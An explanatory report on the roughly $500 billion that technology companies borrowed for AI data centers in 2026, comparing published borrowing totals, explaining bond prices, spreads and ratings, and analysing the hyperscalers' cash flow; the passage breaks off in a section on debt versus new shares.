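# Technology companies' $500 billion of AI borrowing in 2026 and its effect on bond markets

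## What was reported in October 2026, and how corporate bonds work

In 2026 American technology companies borrowed heavily to build the data centers that run artificial intelligence (AI). They raised much of the money by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade among themselves. Several of these companies are among the most profitable in the world and had until recently paid for most of their growth with their own cash. By autumn the borrowing had grown large enough that analysts were asking how it affected credit markets as a whole, including the market for US government debt.

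On October 6, 2026, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that technology companies had borrowed about $500 billion for AI in the nine months since January. In the report, which The Straits Times published as *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), AFP named Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies borrowing to buy chips, servers and data centers. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, a firm that advises on fund-raising, estimated for AFP that AI accounted for 25% of all corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years earlier. A computer-written summary above the Straits Times version mistakenly dates the $500 billion from 2024. AFP's own text, both there and in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*, counts from January 2026.

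AFP also wrote that the borrowing had risen from "next to nothing in 2024", which needs correcting. Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Costly AI Bet Rides on Hundreds of Billions of Debt* (2025) reported that technology companies had raised about $157 billion in US public bond markets by late September 2025, some 70% more than in the same period of 2024. That implies they raised roughly $92 billion in the first nine months of 2024. AFP may have meant borrowing for AI alone, but it gave no source for either amount.

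AFP reported that investors were still buying the bonds eagerly, though for returns "unthinkable for such blue-chip companies not long ago". Meta had offered more than 7% a year, and riskier data-center specialists more than 9%. AFP also linked the borrowing to rising US interest rates. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert Financial, argued that an investor who would otherwise lend to the government "might decide to buy Microsoft" instead, so Washington has to pay more to attract lenders. AFP named inflation, fed by the war against Iran and high energy prices, as the other cause of the rise. Neither Malek nor Della Fave estimated how much of the rise came from AI borrowing.

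Bloomberg examined the same borrowing from the lenders' side in the same week, and Chinese financial sites relayed its findings. 金融界's *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧* (2026) does not credit Bloomberg. But 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了* attributes several of the same figures to Bloomberg and includes the same remark from a fund manager, so the two very probably draw on one report.

金融界 also gives a total of nearly $500 billion, but names different borrowers: Oracle, a software and cloud company; Broadcom, a chip designer; and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over the AI developer xAI in 2026. The matching totals may cover different sets of companies. Most of the detail it adds to AFP's account is about market strain. Highly rated US companies had made nine bond sales of $25 billion or more since January, the most in any year, and most of these were by technology companies. In earlier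 years such sales were rare, companies mostly used them to pay for takeovers, and banks often spent months preparing investors. Technology had become one of the worst-performing parts of the credit market, and the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, had jumped.

Steven Kohlenstein, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, worried that lenders' money was going to relatively few companies that all depend on one AI investment cycle, even where the bonds are issued under different names. The account attributes the bonds' weakness more to too many being issued at once than to any real decline in the borrowers' finances, although its headline mentions fears of default. Most of the large borrowers were still profitable, and the weakness in their bonds had not spread to the rest of the market.

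### Bonds, prices and yields

A company that sells a bond promises to pay the buyer a fixed sum every year, called the coupon, and to repay the full amount, called the face value, on a set date, when the bond matures. The buyer can hold the bond until then or sell it to someone else at the market price.

Take a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of $50 a year. A buyer who pays $1,000 earns 5% a year. Suppose that the next day similar companies start offering 6% on new bonds. Nobody will now pay $1,000 for $50 a year when the same money buys $60 a year elsewhere. The price of the old bond has to fall until its buyer also earns 6%, partly from the coupons and partly from getting back $1,000 on something that cost less. That happens at about $926:

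50/1.06 + 50/1.06² + … + 50/1.06¹⁰ + 1,000/1.06¹⁰ ≈ 926

The yield is the rate in the denominators, the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds to maturity. A higher yield makes every term in the sum smaller, so price and yield always move in opposite directions. If the same bond had thirty years to run instead of ten, its price would drop to about $862, because its owner would have to accept the low coupon for longer.

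Real bonds behaved this way in the autumn of 2026. *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, quotes a press account of a five-year bond from CoreWeave, which rents out data-center capacity. Between July and October, the bond's yield rose from 10% to 15% and its price fell by 16%. This is close to the formula's result, in which a five-year bond with a 10% coupon, bought at face value, loses about 17% when its yield rises to 15%. In October, 许's *CDS集体狂飙、“SpaceX们”仍在疯狂借钱！AI债务狂潮还能坚持多久？* reported that a SpaceX bond due in 2056 was trading at about 85 cents on the dollar.

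A fall in price like this doesn't change what the company pays on the bond it has already sold, because the coupon stays the same. Any investor who has to sell early takes the loss. The company will have to pay more when it next borrows, because investors will not accept 10% on a new CoreWeave bond while an old one yields 15%.

### Treasury bonds, spreads and ratings

Treasury bonds, or Treasuries, are the debt of the US federal government. Investors regard them as about the safest dollar loans, since the government can tax a large economy and owes its debts in a currency it issues. Other borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. If the government pays 5.3% for ten years, as AFP reported in early October, no lender has a reason to accept 5.2% from a company that might fail. Rates on mortgages and car loans tend to follow Treasury yields for much the same reason.

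The spread is the yield on a company's bond minus the yield on a Treasury bond of similar maturity. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. 정 (2026), in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*, cites Reuters figures from late October that put the spread at about 115 basis points for AI-related corporate bonds, against an average of 78 for all US companies with good credit ratings. On a $25 billion bond sale, that difference of 37 basis points comes to $92.5 million a year. The comparison is rough because such averages mix bonds of different maturities and credit quality.

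A company's borrowing cost can therefore rise because Treasury yields have risen, because its own spread has widened, or both. AFP reported that a Meta bond had paid more than 7%, but did not say which one. With ten-year Treasuries at 5.3%, about three quarters of a 7% yield is what the US government itself was paying, and less than two percentage points reflect lenders' view of Meta. Spreads and Treasury yields can also move in opposite directions. On October 23, 정 reports, the spread on corporate bonds worldwide widened to as much as 129 basis points, its highest since May 2025, when Treasury yields had fallen more than 20 basis points from their recent peak.

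Lenders also rely on credit ratings, which are opinions from specialist agencies on how likely a borrower is to repay. The three main agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. On the scale S&P and Fitch use, ratings from AAA, the highest, down to BBB- are investment grade. Bonds rated below BBB- are called high yield, or "junk". This cutoff matters because many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold few junk bonds or none.

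The largest technology companies are rated far above junk. Quartz reports ratings between AA- and AAA for Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon. Oracle is much closer to junk. After its bond sale in February 2026, the trading platform BondbloX listed it at BBB, with the equivalent grade from Moody's, two steps above junk. Agencies revise ratings only occasionally, while a spread can change with every trade, so the two sometimes indicate different levels of risk. In October SpaceX still had a BBB rating, according to 董, though 许 described its spread as close to junk level.

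### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) lists five in the United States: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Oracle have very strong credit ratings and large businesses outside AI.

Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out data-center capacity for AI and depend heavily on debt to build it. CoreWeave, the best known, is rated below investment grade. Its customers include hyperscalers, and 董 describes it in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* as a supplier of computing power to Meta and other large technology companies. A neocloud's ability to repay its lenders therefore depends partly on how much capacity much richer companies keep renting. Broadcom, SpaceX and the chip designer Nvidia are neither hyperscalers nor neoclouds, but all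 three have borrowed or arranged debt for AI, and totals for "technology borrowing" may include them.

### Timeline, January to November 2026

- Early January: companies sell $15.5 billion of bonds in two weeks, by the count of The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- February: Oracle sells $25 billion of bonds.
- March 7: Gerut (2026), in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’*, describes a "$1 trillion borrowing binge".
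- June: Nvidia sells $25 billion of bonds, its first such sale in five years, according to Fortune (2026).
- June: SpaceX lists its shares and, two weeks later, sells $25 billion of bonds, by 董's account.
- July 17: Fortune reports that Wall Street has become less eager to lend.
- Late July: default swaps on Oracle reach a record 212 basis points, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).
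- August 22: The Star's *Big Tech’s debt drives credit risk* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that average corporate spreads remain near historic lows.
- September 22: Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), reports caution toward AI bonds and keen bidding for others.
- Late September: the Bank of England warns of the risk of a "sharper correction" in markets.
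- October 6: AFP reports $500 billion of technology borrowing since January.
- October 8: default swaps on Oracle close at a record 261 basis points.
- October 15: DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reports heavy buying of swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle.
- October 29: Bloomberg reports that global bond sales for the year have reached $6.61 trillion, already a record.
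- November 28: Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*, reports new highs for both companies' swaps.
- November 30: the head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco publishes Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*

### Three claims to test

According to the October reports, technology companies borrowed about $500 billion in nine months. Whether that figure is right depends on which companies, forms of debt and purposes one counts, and neither AFP nor 金融界 specified what it counted.

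According to the reports, lenders have also repriced this debt, meaning they now charge these companies more for the risk of lending to them. Evidence for this has to come from spreads (the extra yield over Treasuries), ideally compared with those of similarly rated companies that have little to do with AI. High yields alone are not enough, because Treasury yields were at their highest since 2002.

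The claim that AI borrowing has helped push up US interest rates has the widest consequences, since, if true, it would affect anyone with a mortgage as well as the Treasury. It is also the hardest to check, because Malek argues that the borrowing raises rates but doesn't estimate by how much, and war and inflation were also pushing Treasury yields up in the same months.

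## How much was borrowed, and by whom

No official register records borrowing for AI. A company that sells a bond tells investors what the money is for, but it often writes only "general corporate purposes", which can cover a data center, a takeover or the repayment of an older bond. Anyone who wants a total for AI can count everything a chosen group of companies borrows, or only the deals with a clear link to data centers and chips. Both methods involve judgment, and by late November 2026 the published totals for the year ran from about $230 billion to more than $680 billion.

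### The published totals

AFP's $500 billion falls near the middle of that range. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) reported on October 29 that cloud companies and data-center developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds since January, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

The highest figure comes from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Its Financial Stability Report, published on November 13, included its first section on how companies pay for data centers. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed found that sales of debt tied to "advanced computing" had passed $680 billion by October. Two weeks later, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited both this figure and a market estimate of $599 billion, but did not say who made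 the estimate. It also gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the bonds of the five hyperscalers alone.

The fund manager Vanguard calculated from Bloomberg data that the five hyperscalers had sold $132 billion of bonds by July 31, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. In mid-July, 新浪网's *AI算力烧钱不止！六大科技巨头年内发债规模已达2440亿美元* (2026) put the bond sales of six large technology companies at about $244 billion.

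| Total for 2026 | Date | Source | Borrowers covered | Debt covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $132 billion | To July 31 | Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Bonds |
| About $244 billion | Mid-July | 新浪网 | Six companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia | Bonds |
| $228–296 billion | Published November 28 | EconoTimes | The five hyperscalers | Bonds |
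| Nearly $368 billion | Late October | 金融界 | Cloud companies and data-center developers | Bonds, apparently of all ratings |
| About $500 billion | Published October 6 | AFP, in The Straits Times | "Tech sector", including Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft | Not specified |
| $599 billion | Published November 28 | EconoTimes | "AI-related" borrowers, not listed | Not specified |
| More than $680 billion | October | Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | Issuers of debt tied to advanced computing | Public deals and Rule 144A securities |

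Timing explains only part of the difference between these estimates. The Fed's count stops in October but is larger than the estimate EconoTimes published a month later. Which companies are counted matters more. Bloomberg counted about $157 billion of US public bond sales by technology companies in the first nine months of 2025. 金融界's category must have come to less than $61 billion by late October of that year, since $368 billion is more than six times the 2025 amount. So well over half of the borrowing Bloomberg counted in 2025 came from companies outside 金融界's narrower group. In 2026, a strict reading of that group excludes Nvidia and Broadcom, because they design chips and don't run clouds.

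The two summer counts also cover different, partly overlapping groups of companies. Vanguard counted five and 新浪网 counted six, including Nvidia and probably SpaceX, which 新浪网 tagged in its story. Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Without them, 新浪网's total falls to about $194 billion, still some $60 billion more than Vanguard found for a slightly later date. The most likely explanation is that Vanguard left out bonds in other currencies, since it compared its figure with the supply of investment-grade bonds in the United States. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the hyperscalers were also turning to European bond markets.

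The gap between the $368 billion figure and the totals of $570 billion to $680 billion probably comes from additional companies and from debt other than ordinary corporate bonds, more than from junk bonds. EconoTimes describes the $368 billion as investment-grade bonds and the higher totals as broader measures that include high-yield (junk) bonds. But 金融界 presents the $368 billion as part of a worldwide total of $6.61 trillion that covers both kinds, and its category includes data-center developers, some of which sell junk bonds.

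AFP's $500 billion is plausible as a broad count but too high for the hyperscalers alone, though AFP named only hyperscalers as examples. If the Fed's $680 billion covers ten months, borrowing averaged about $68 billion a month, or roughly $610 billion over the nine months AFP described. AFP's total therefore fits a definition somewhat narrower than the Fed's.

### What the Federal Reserve counts

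The Fed's total includes debt sold in the United States through public offerings or under Rule 144A, but excludes private placements under Section 4(a)(2).

In a public deal, the company registers the bond with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and publishes a prospectus describing its finances and the bond's terms. Anyone may then buy the bond. Registration protects small investors, who can't easily investigate a borrower themselves.

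Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales that involve no public offering from registration. For instance, a data-center developer might borrow $2 billion from three insurance companies that negotiate the terms directly and intend to keep the debt until it matures. The insurers can't freely resell it, and outsiders may never learn the interest rate or even that the deal took place.

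Rule 144A, which the SEC adopted in 1990, lets large institutions trade such debt with each other. The company sells an unregistered bond to a bank, which immediately resells it to these institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities. The bond has a market price and appears in data services much as a public bond does, but individual savers can't buy it. Companies with low credit ratings often borrow this way.

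The Fed counts debt that trades among many investors but misses privately placed debt, such as the insurers' $2 billion. EconoTimes warns against treating the $599 billion as part of the $680 billion, because the smaller total may include private placements that the larger one omits. A full count of AI borrowing would exceed $680 billion, but nobody has established by how much.

The Fed found that AI debt no longer consists only of corporate bonds, according to the summary by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. Some of it is structured credit, meaning securities that pass on the income from a pool of assets such as data-center leases. Some is project finance, in which lenders rely on one project's income for repayment rather than on a whole company. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings still issued most of the $680 billion.

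The total appears to run from January 2026, because the Fed compares it with the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. If so, borrowing averaged $68 billion a month over ten months and would reach about $816 billion by the end of December at that pace. This also fits a forecast for the year. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reported on November 11 that AI-linked borrowing was expected to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

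### Was there "next to nothing in 2024"?

AFP's phrase comes closest to the truth for the five hyperscalers. Vanguard's figures for their bond sales go back to 2020:

| Year | Bonds sold by the five hyperscalers | Share of US investment-grade supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | 4% |
| 2021 | $41.7 billion | 4% |
| 2022 | $47.9 billion | 6% |
| 2023 | $17.2 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $20.1 billion | 2% |
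| 2025 | $93.3 billion | 6% |
| 2026, to July 31 | $132 billion | 11% |

If EconoTimes' range is right, the five hyperscalers' borrowing rose from $20.1 billion in 2024 to between $228 billion and $296 billion in 2026, or 11 to 15 times as much. The 2024 figure is 4% of AFP's $500 billion, but that comparison exaggerates the growth because AFP's total includes other companies.

Measuring from 2024 also makes the growth look faster, because the hyperscalers sold less than half as many bonds that year as in 2020. They were already regular borrowers before AI became their main expense. Measured from 2020, the increase is about five- or sixfold.

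The phrase is wrong for AI or technology borrowing as a whole. The Fed found $130 billion of debt tied to advanced computing as early as 2023, and Bloomberg's numbers imply about $92 billion of technology bonds in the first nine months of 2024. Della Fave's estimate in the AFP article, that AI made up 4% of corporate bond sales two years earlier, also contradicts it. Vanguard's figure of $20.1 billion was about 2% of US investment-grade supply, so total supply was roughly $1 trillion, and 4% of that is $40 billion.

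The $500 billion figure also excludes 2025, when much of the change began. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that hyperscalers' bond sales topped $100 billion that year. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that most of the bonds had maturities of more than five years. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) estimated that the whole AI sector borrowed at least $200 billion in 2025, and noted that this was probably too low because many deals are private.

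The Straits Times wrongly dates the whole $500 billion to 2024 in the description it supplies to search engines, a larger mistake than the one in its computer-written summary.

### Borrowing by company

Amazon sold more bonds in 2026 than any other company in the world, and Alphabet came second, according to 金融界. Five of the ten largest corporate issuers in the US market were technology companies. John Servidea, who helps run investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, said the ranking of the main issuers had changed radically within a year.

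金融界 also ranks Amazon fourth among borrowers of every kind, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain. The ranking presumably covers only bonds that banks sell on a borrower's behalf, and leaves out the regular auctions where governments sell most of their bonds. If it included those auctions, the US Treasury, which borrows far more than any of them, would rank above Amazon.

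Two other comparisons in the article also leave out the bonds that the US government sells at auction. The first is that cloud companies and data-center developers accounted for about a third of the growth in worldwide bond sales in 2026. This agrees with the article's other numbers. Worldwide sales rose 15%, or about $860 billion, to $6.61 trillion, and the group's own sales rose by at least $307 billion. The second is that the group's additional borrowing was twice that of governments.

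The counts include different companies, as this table shows for the eight largest. The last column shows which companies belong to a group, discussed below, whose total existing debt the Fed adds up.

| Company | Bond sales in 2026 | Vanguard's five | 新浪网's six | Fed's seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Largest corporate seller worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet | Second largest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
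| Meta | Less than Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle | $25 billion in February, more in autumn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Probably small in the first half | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Nvidia | $25 billion in June | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | $25 billion in June, more in autumn | No | Apparently | No |
| Broadcom | Heavy sales in autumn | No | Apparently not | Yes |

By mid-July, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX had sold at least $75 billion of debt between them. If SpaceX was the sixth company in 新浪网's total, the three largest borrowers, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, had sold at most about $169 billion, or an average of about $56 billion each, in little more than half a year. They made further large sales in the autumn.

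The evidence that Microsoft was a major seller of new bonds in 2026 is weak. AFP lists it among the companies "raising debt hand over fist", and Malek used its bonds as his example of what investors might buy instead of Treasuries, but neither gave an amount. 新浪网 names five other companies and tags a sixth, but doesn't mention Microsoft, which would have belonged on that list if it had sold bonds on the scale of Nvidia or SpaceX by July. Malek's remark is therefore better read as an illustration than as a description of what investors were doing. Microsoft may have borrowed later in the year, and it also has large lease commitments, which are not included in a count of bonds.

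### Debt outstanding

All the totals above measure issuance, the amount of new debt sold in a period. Debt outstanding is what borrowers still owe on a given day. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds to repay $10 billion of old ones adds $10 billion to issuance and nothing to debt outstanding.

The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding in October 2026. If this estimate and the $680 billion cover the same kinds of debt, and borrowers have repaid little of it, about three fifths of the debt was less than a year old. In that case, most of it has never been through a downturn in AI spending. The Fed cautions that large private credit deals make the full amount hard to measure.

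Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in a speech in Milan on November 16 that he expected the debt on the balance sheets of seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) to exceed $800 billion before the end of the year. This is separate from the forecast of $800 billion in new borrowing during 2026, which covers many more borrowers and only one year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the seven had already passed $800 billion by the middle of 2026. Barr's version is more likely to be right, because he probably wouldn't have said in November that he still expected something that had happened in June. Neither figure includes the more than $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and purchase contracts that the companies have signed but don't report as debt.

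Dina's total is much smaller than the Fed's. In July he reported that the five hyperscalers had doubled their debt to $350 billion. The Fed also counts Nvidia and Broadcom, but they would have to owe about $450 billion between them to account for the gap, far more than either has borrowed. Borrowing in the second half of the year explains part of the gap. Different definitions of debt probably explain more, because some analysts include leases already in use, which accountants record as liabilities, while others count only bonds and loans.

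In October, AFP put Oracle's debt at $125 billion, equal to more than a third of the total Dina had reported for all five hyperscalers three months earlier.

### AI's share of corporate bond sales

The Fed estimated that AI accounted for about 31% of corporate bond sales in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Della Fave estimated 25%, up from 4% two years earlier. Both estimates show AI going from a minor borrower to one of the largest, and they differ mostly because they measure AI's share of different totals.

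Della Fave measured AI borrowing as a share of all corporate bonds, while the Fed used only investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, which excludes banks, insurers and junk-rated borrowers. Banks are normally among the largest sellers of bonds because they borrow to fund their lending. If companies sell $100 billion of bonds in a month, including $25 billion for AI and $20 billion by banks, AI's share is 25%. Excluding the banks raises it to 31% (25 out of 80). The real adjustment is more complicated because excluding junk bonds also removes the AI debt of neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

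At least $130 billion of the Fed's $680 billion must be junk bonds, structured credit or other debt outside the market to which its 31% refers, investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies. US corporate bond sales in 2026 came to a record $1.76 trillion, according to the late-October article by 정. Even if nonfinancial companies with investment-grade ratings had sold all of those bonds, 31% of them would be only about $546 billion.

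Vanguard's 11% is lower than either estimate because it covers only the five hyperscalers and stops in July. It also measures their borrowing against a total that includes banks. 金融界 reports that financial institutions' share of US corporate bond sales in 2026 was the lowest in at least ten years.

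## Why companies with large profits need to borrow

A company takes in cash from its customers and pays its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. What remains is operating cash flow. From this it buys buildings, servers and chips, and analysts call whatever is left free cash flow:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

Alphabet defines the term this way, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). But Amazon first deducts from its purchases any money it gets from selling old equipment and from incentives.

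Free cash flow is calculated before dividends and share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from shareholders. A company has to pay for both out of free cash flow. If free cash flow is too small to cover them, or negative, the company must draw on its savings, borrow, or sell new shares.

### Why profit and cash differ

Profit can be high while free cash flow is negative, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years the company expects to use it, in yearly charges called depreciation.

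Suppose a company takes in $30 billion a year after running costs and spends $50 billion on servers that will last five years. Leaving tax aside, depreciation is $10 billion a year, so the company reports a first-year profit of $20 billion. Its free cash flow that year is minus $20 billion. If it buys nothing more, it reports the same $20 billion profit in each of the next four years while collecting $30 billion in cash. Over the five years, profit and free cash flow both add up to $100 billion.

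Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year before depreciation and buys $50 billion of servers every year, which it depreciates over five years. Depreciation rises by $10 billion a year and reaches $50 billion in the fifth year, when the company reports a loss of $20 billion. When investment is growing fast, profits don't yet include most of the cost of the new equipment.

Chips wear out or become outdated faster than buildings, so companies deduct their cost from profit sooner. Microsoft spent about 75% of its capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2026 on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

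In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's profit for ordinary shareholders was $26.2 billion, but its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. The amounts below come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, except for the "other" line, which is the remainder.

| Alphabet, July to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net profit | 26.5 |
| Add back depreciation | 8.4 |
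| Add back pay given in shares | 8.6 |
| Add back losses on investments | 9.0 |
| Other items that involved no cash | 7.2 |
| Cash tied up in stock, unpaid bills and similar items | −17.4 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 |

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit. The $43 billion difference is larger than its net profit.

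Without the $17.4 billion tied up in day-to-day business, Alphabet would have had about $8 billion left over. A year earlier, the same items had added $3.8 billion to its cash. Part of the change came from inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet has begun selling its own AI chips to other companies as complete systems, which probably explains much of the increase. Some of this cash should come back when customers pay for the systems, so the summer's deficit was partly a matter of timing. Timing does not explain the rise in capital expenditure, from $24 billion to $51.4 billion in a year.

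Gains and losses on investments distort profit too. Amazon reported a profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mostly from its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. A stake that has risen in value can't pay for a data center unless the owner sells it or borrows against it. Alphabet's earnings per share fell from $9.11 in the second quarter (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*) to $2.12 in the third, while its operating income only slipped from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion.

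### The gap at five companies

Amazon had by far the largest shortfall in the third quarter. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the company took in $42.4 billion of operating cash and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a gap of about $35 billion. Its profit for the quarter was $20.7 billion.

Amazon (2026) also reported a figure of $42.4 billion, but this was its negative free cash flow over the twelve months to September, and the match is a coincidence. The deficit was $7.6 billion over the twelve months to June, so it grew by $34.8 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the total. That increase is consistent with Moltzen's quarterly gap if Amazon roughly broke even in the third quarter of 2025.

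| Company | Quarter ended | Operating cash ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | September 30 | 42.4 | 77.3 | −34.9 |
| Alphabet | September 30 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Oracle | August 31 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 |
| Meta | September 30 | About 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | September 30 | More than its cash purchases | 45.2, including finance leases | Positive |

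Four of the five companies together spent about $51 billion more than they took in, and Amazon accounted for two thirds of that.

The companies' quarters nearly match, although their labels differ. Microsoft and Oracle call this the first quarter of fiscal 2027 because their financial years start in July and June, respectively. Their definitions of capital expenditure differ more. Microsoft's figure includes equipment under finance leases, which a company pays for in installments and accounts for much as if it owned it. Microsoft counts this equipment before paying for most of it, so the $45.2 billion is not the cash it spent during the quarter.

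Meta's operating cash in the table is the sum of its capital expenditure of $34.91 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026) and its free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the deficit to legal settlements worth billions of dollars as well as AI. If Meta paid the settlements during the quarter, they alone could account for the $2.12 billion deficit.

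Oracle's operating cash flow makes its underlying business look stronger than it is. 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) gives Oracle's quarterly revenue as $19.35 billion, but its operating cash flow was $23.1 billion. A company can't collect more from a quarter's sales than the sales are worth, so the extra cash most likely came from customers paying in advance for computing power, which Oracle will have to provide later without further payment. Its profit was $4.7 billion, about a sixth of its $28.5 billion capital expenditure.

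Microsoft was the exception because its free cash flow was still positive. It earned $36.6 billion and paid shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and buybacks, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a "widening financial divide" among the biggest spenders. Even so, Microsoft joined Oracle, Meta and Alphabet in selling bonds between October 29 and November 5, so a cash shortfall can't be the only reason these companies borrow.

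### When cash stopped covering the spending

Amazon reports its cash flow over rolling twelve-month periods, which smooths out the holiday season. It had $38.2 billion left after capital expenditure in 2024 and $11.2 billion in 2025. That fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, and became a deficit in the twelve months to June. In the table below, the middle column is the difference between the other two.

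| Twelve months to | Operating cash ($ billion) | Equipment purchases, net ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

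Amazon's business was not bringing in less cash. Operating cash rose by 45% between the first and last rows, but purchases rose by 171%.

Alphabet went into deficit at about the same time. Its quarterly figures are based on Rijo's numbers and EconoTimes' second-quarter figure. Those for late 2025 and early 2026 are calculated from longer periods and may be slightly off because of rounding.

| Quarter | Operating cash ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
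|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Alphabet still had $19.7 billion left over in the twelve months to September 2026, because the two strong quarters at the start outweighed the later deficits. This was 73% less than in the previous twelve months.

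Oracle's operating cash flow was already $0.4 billion short of its capital expenditure in the quarter to August 2025. Its capital expenditure was $8.5 billion that quarter, less than a third of what it spent in the same quarter a year later.

Borrowing began to increase before Amazon and Alphabet ran deficits. By Vanguard's count, the five hyperscalers' bond sales more than quadrupled in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet still had about $88 billion of combined free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2025. Some of that money went to shareholders. Alphabet was buying back its own shares in the summer of 2025 but bought none a year later. The companies also expected their spending to rise soon.

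In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded its cash from operations by only about $5 billion, yet it sold roughly $81 billion of bonds, by EconoTimes' figures, and about $85 billion of shares. It probably spent some of the extra money on dividends, acquisitions and investments in other companies. Much of the rest must have been raised in advance for data centers it has yet to pay for. So the amount a company borrows in a year is a poor measure of its cash shortfall.

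Repaying old debt explains little of the borrowing. The bonds that Moltzen lists as due in 2027 at Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet total about $15 billion, which is less than Amazon spent on equipment in an average three weeks of the summer.

### Debt or new shares

A company that sells new shares instead of bonds has nothing to repay, but the new shareholders own part of every future profit. This leaves existing shareholders with a smaller portion, an effect called dilution.

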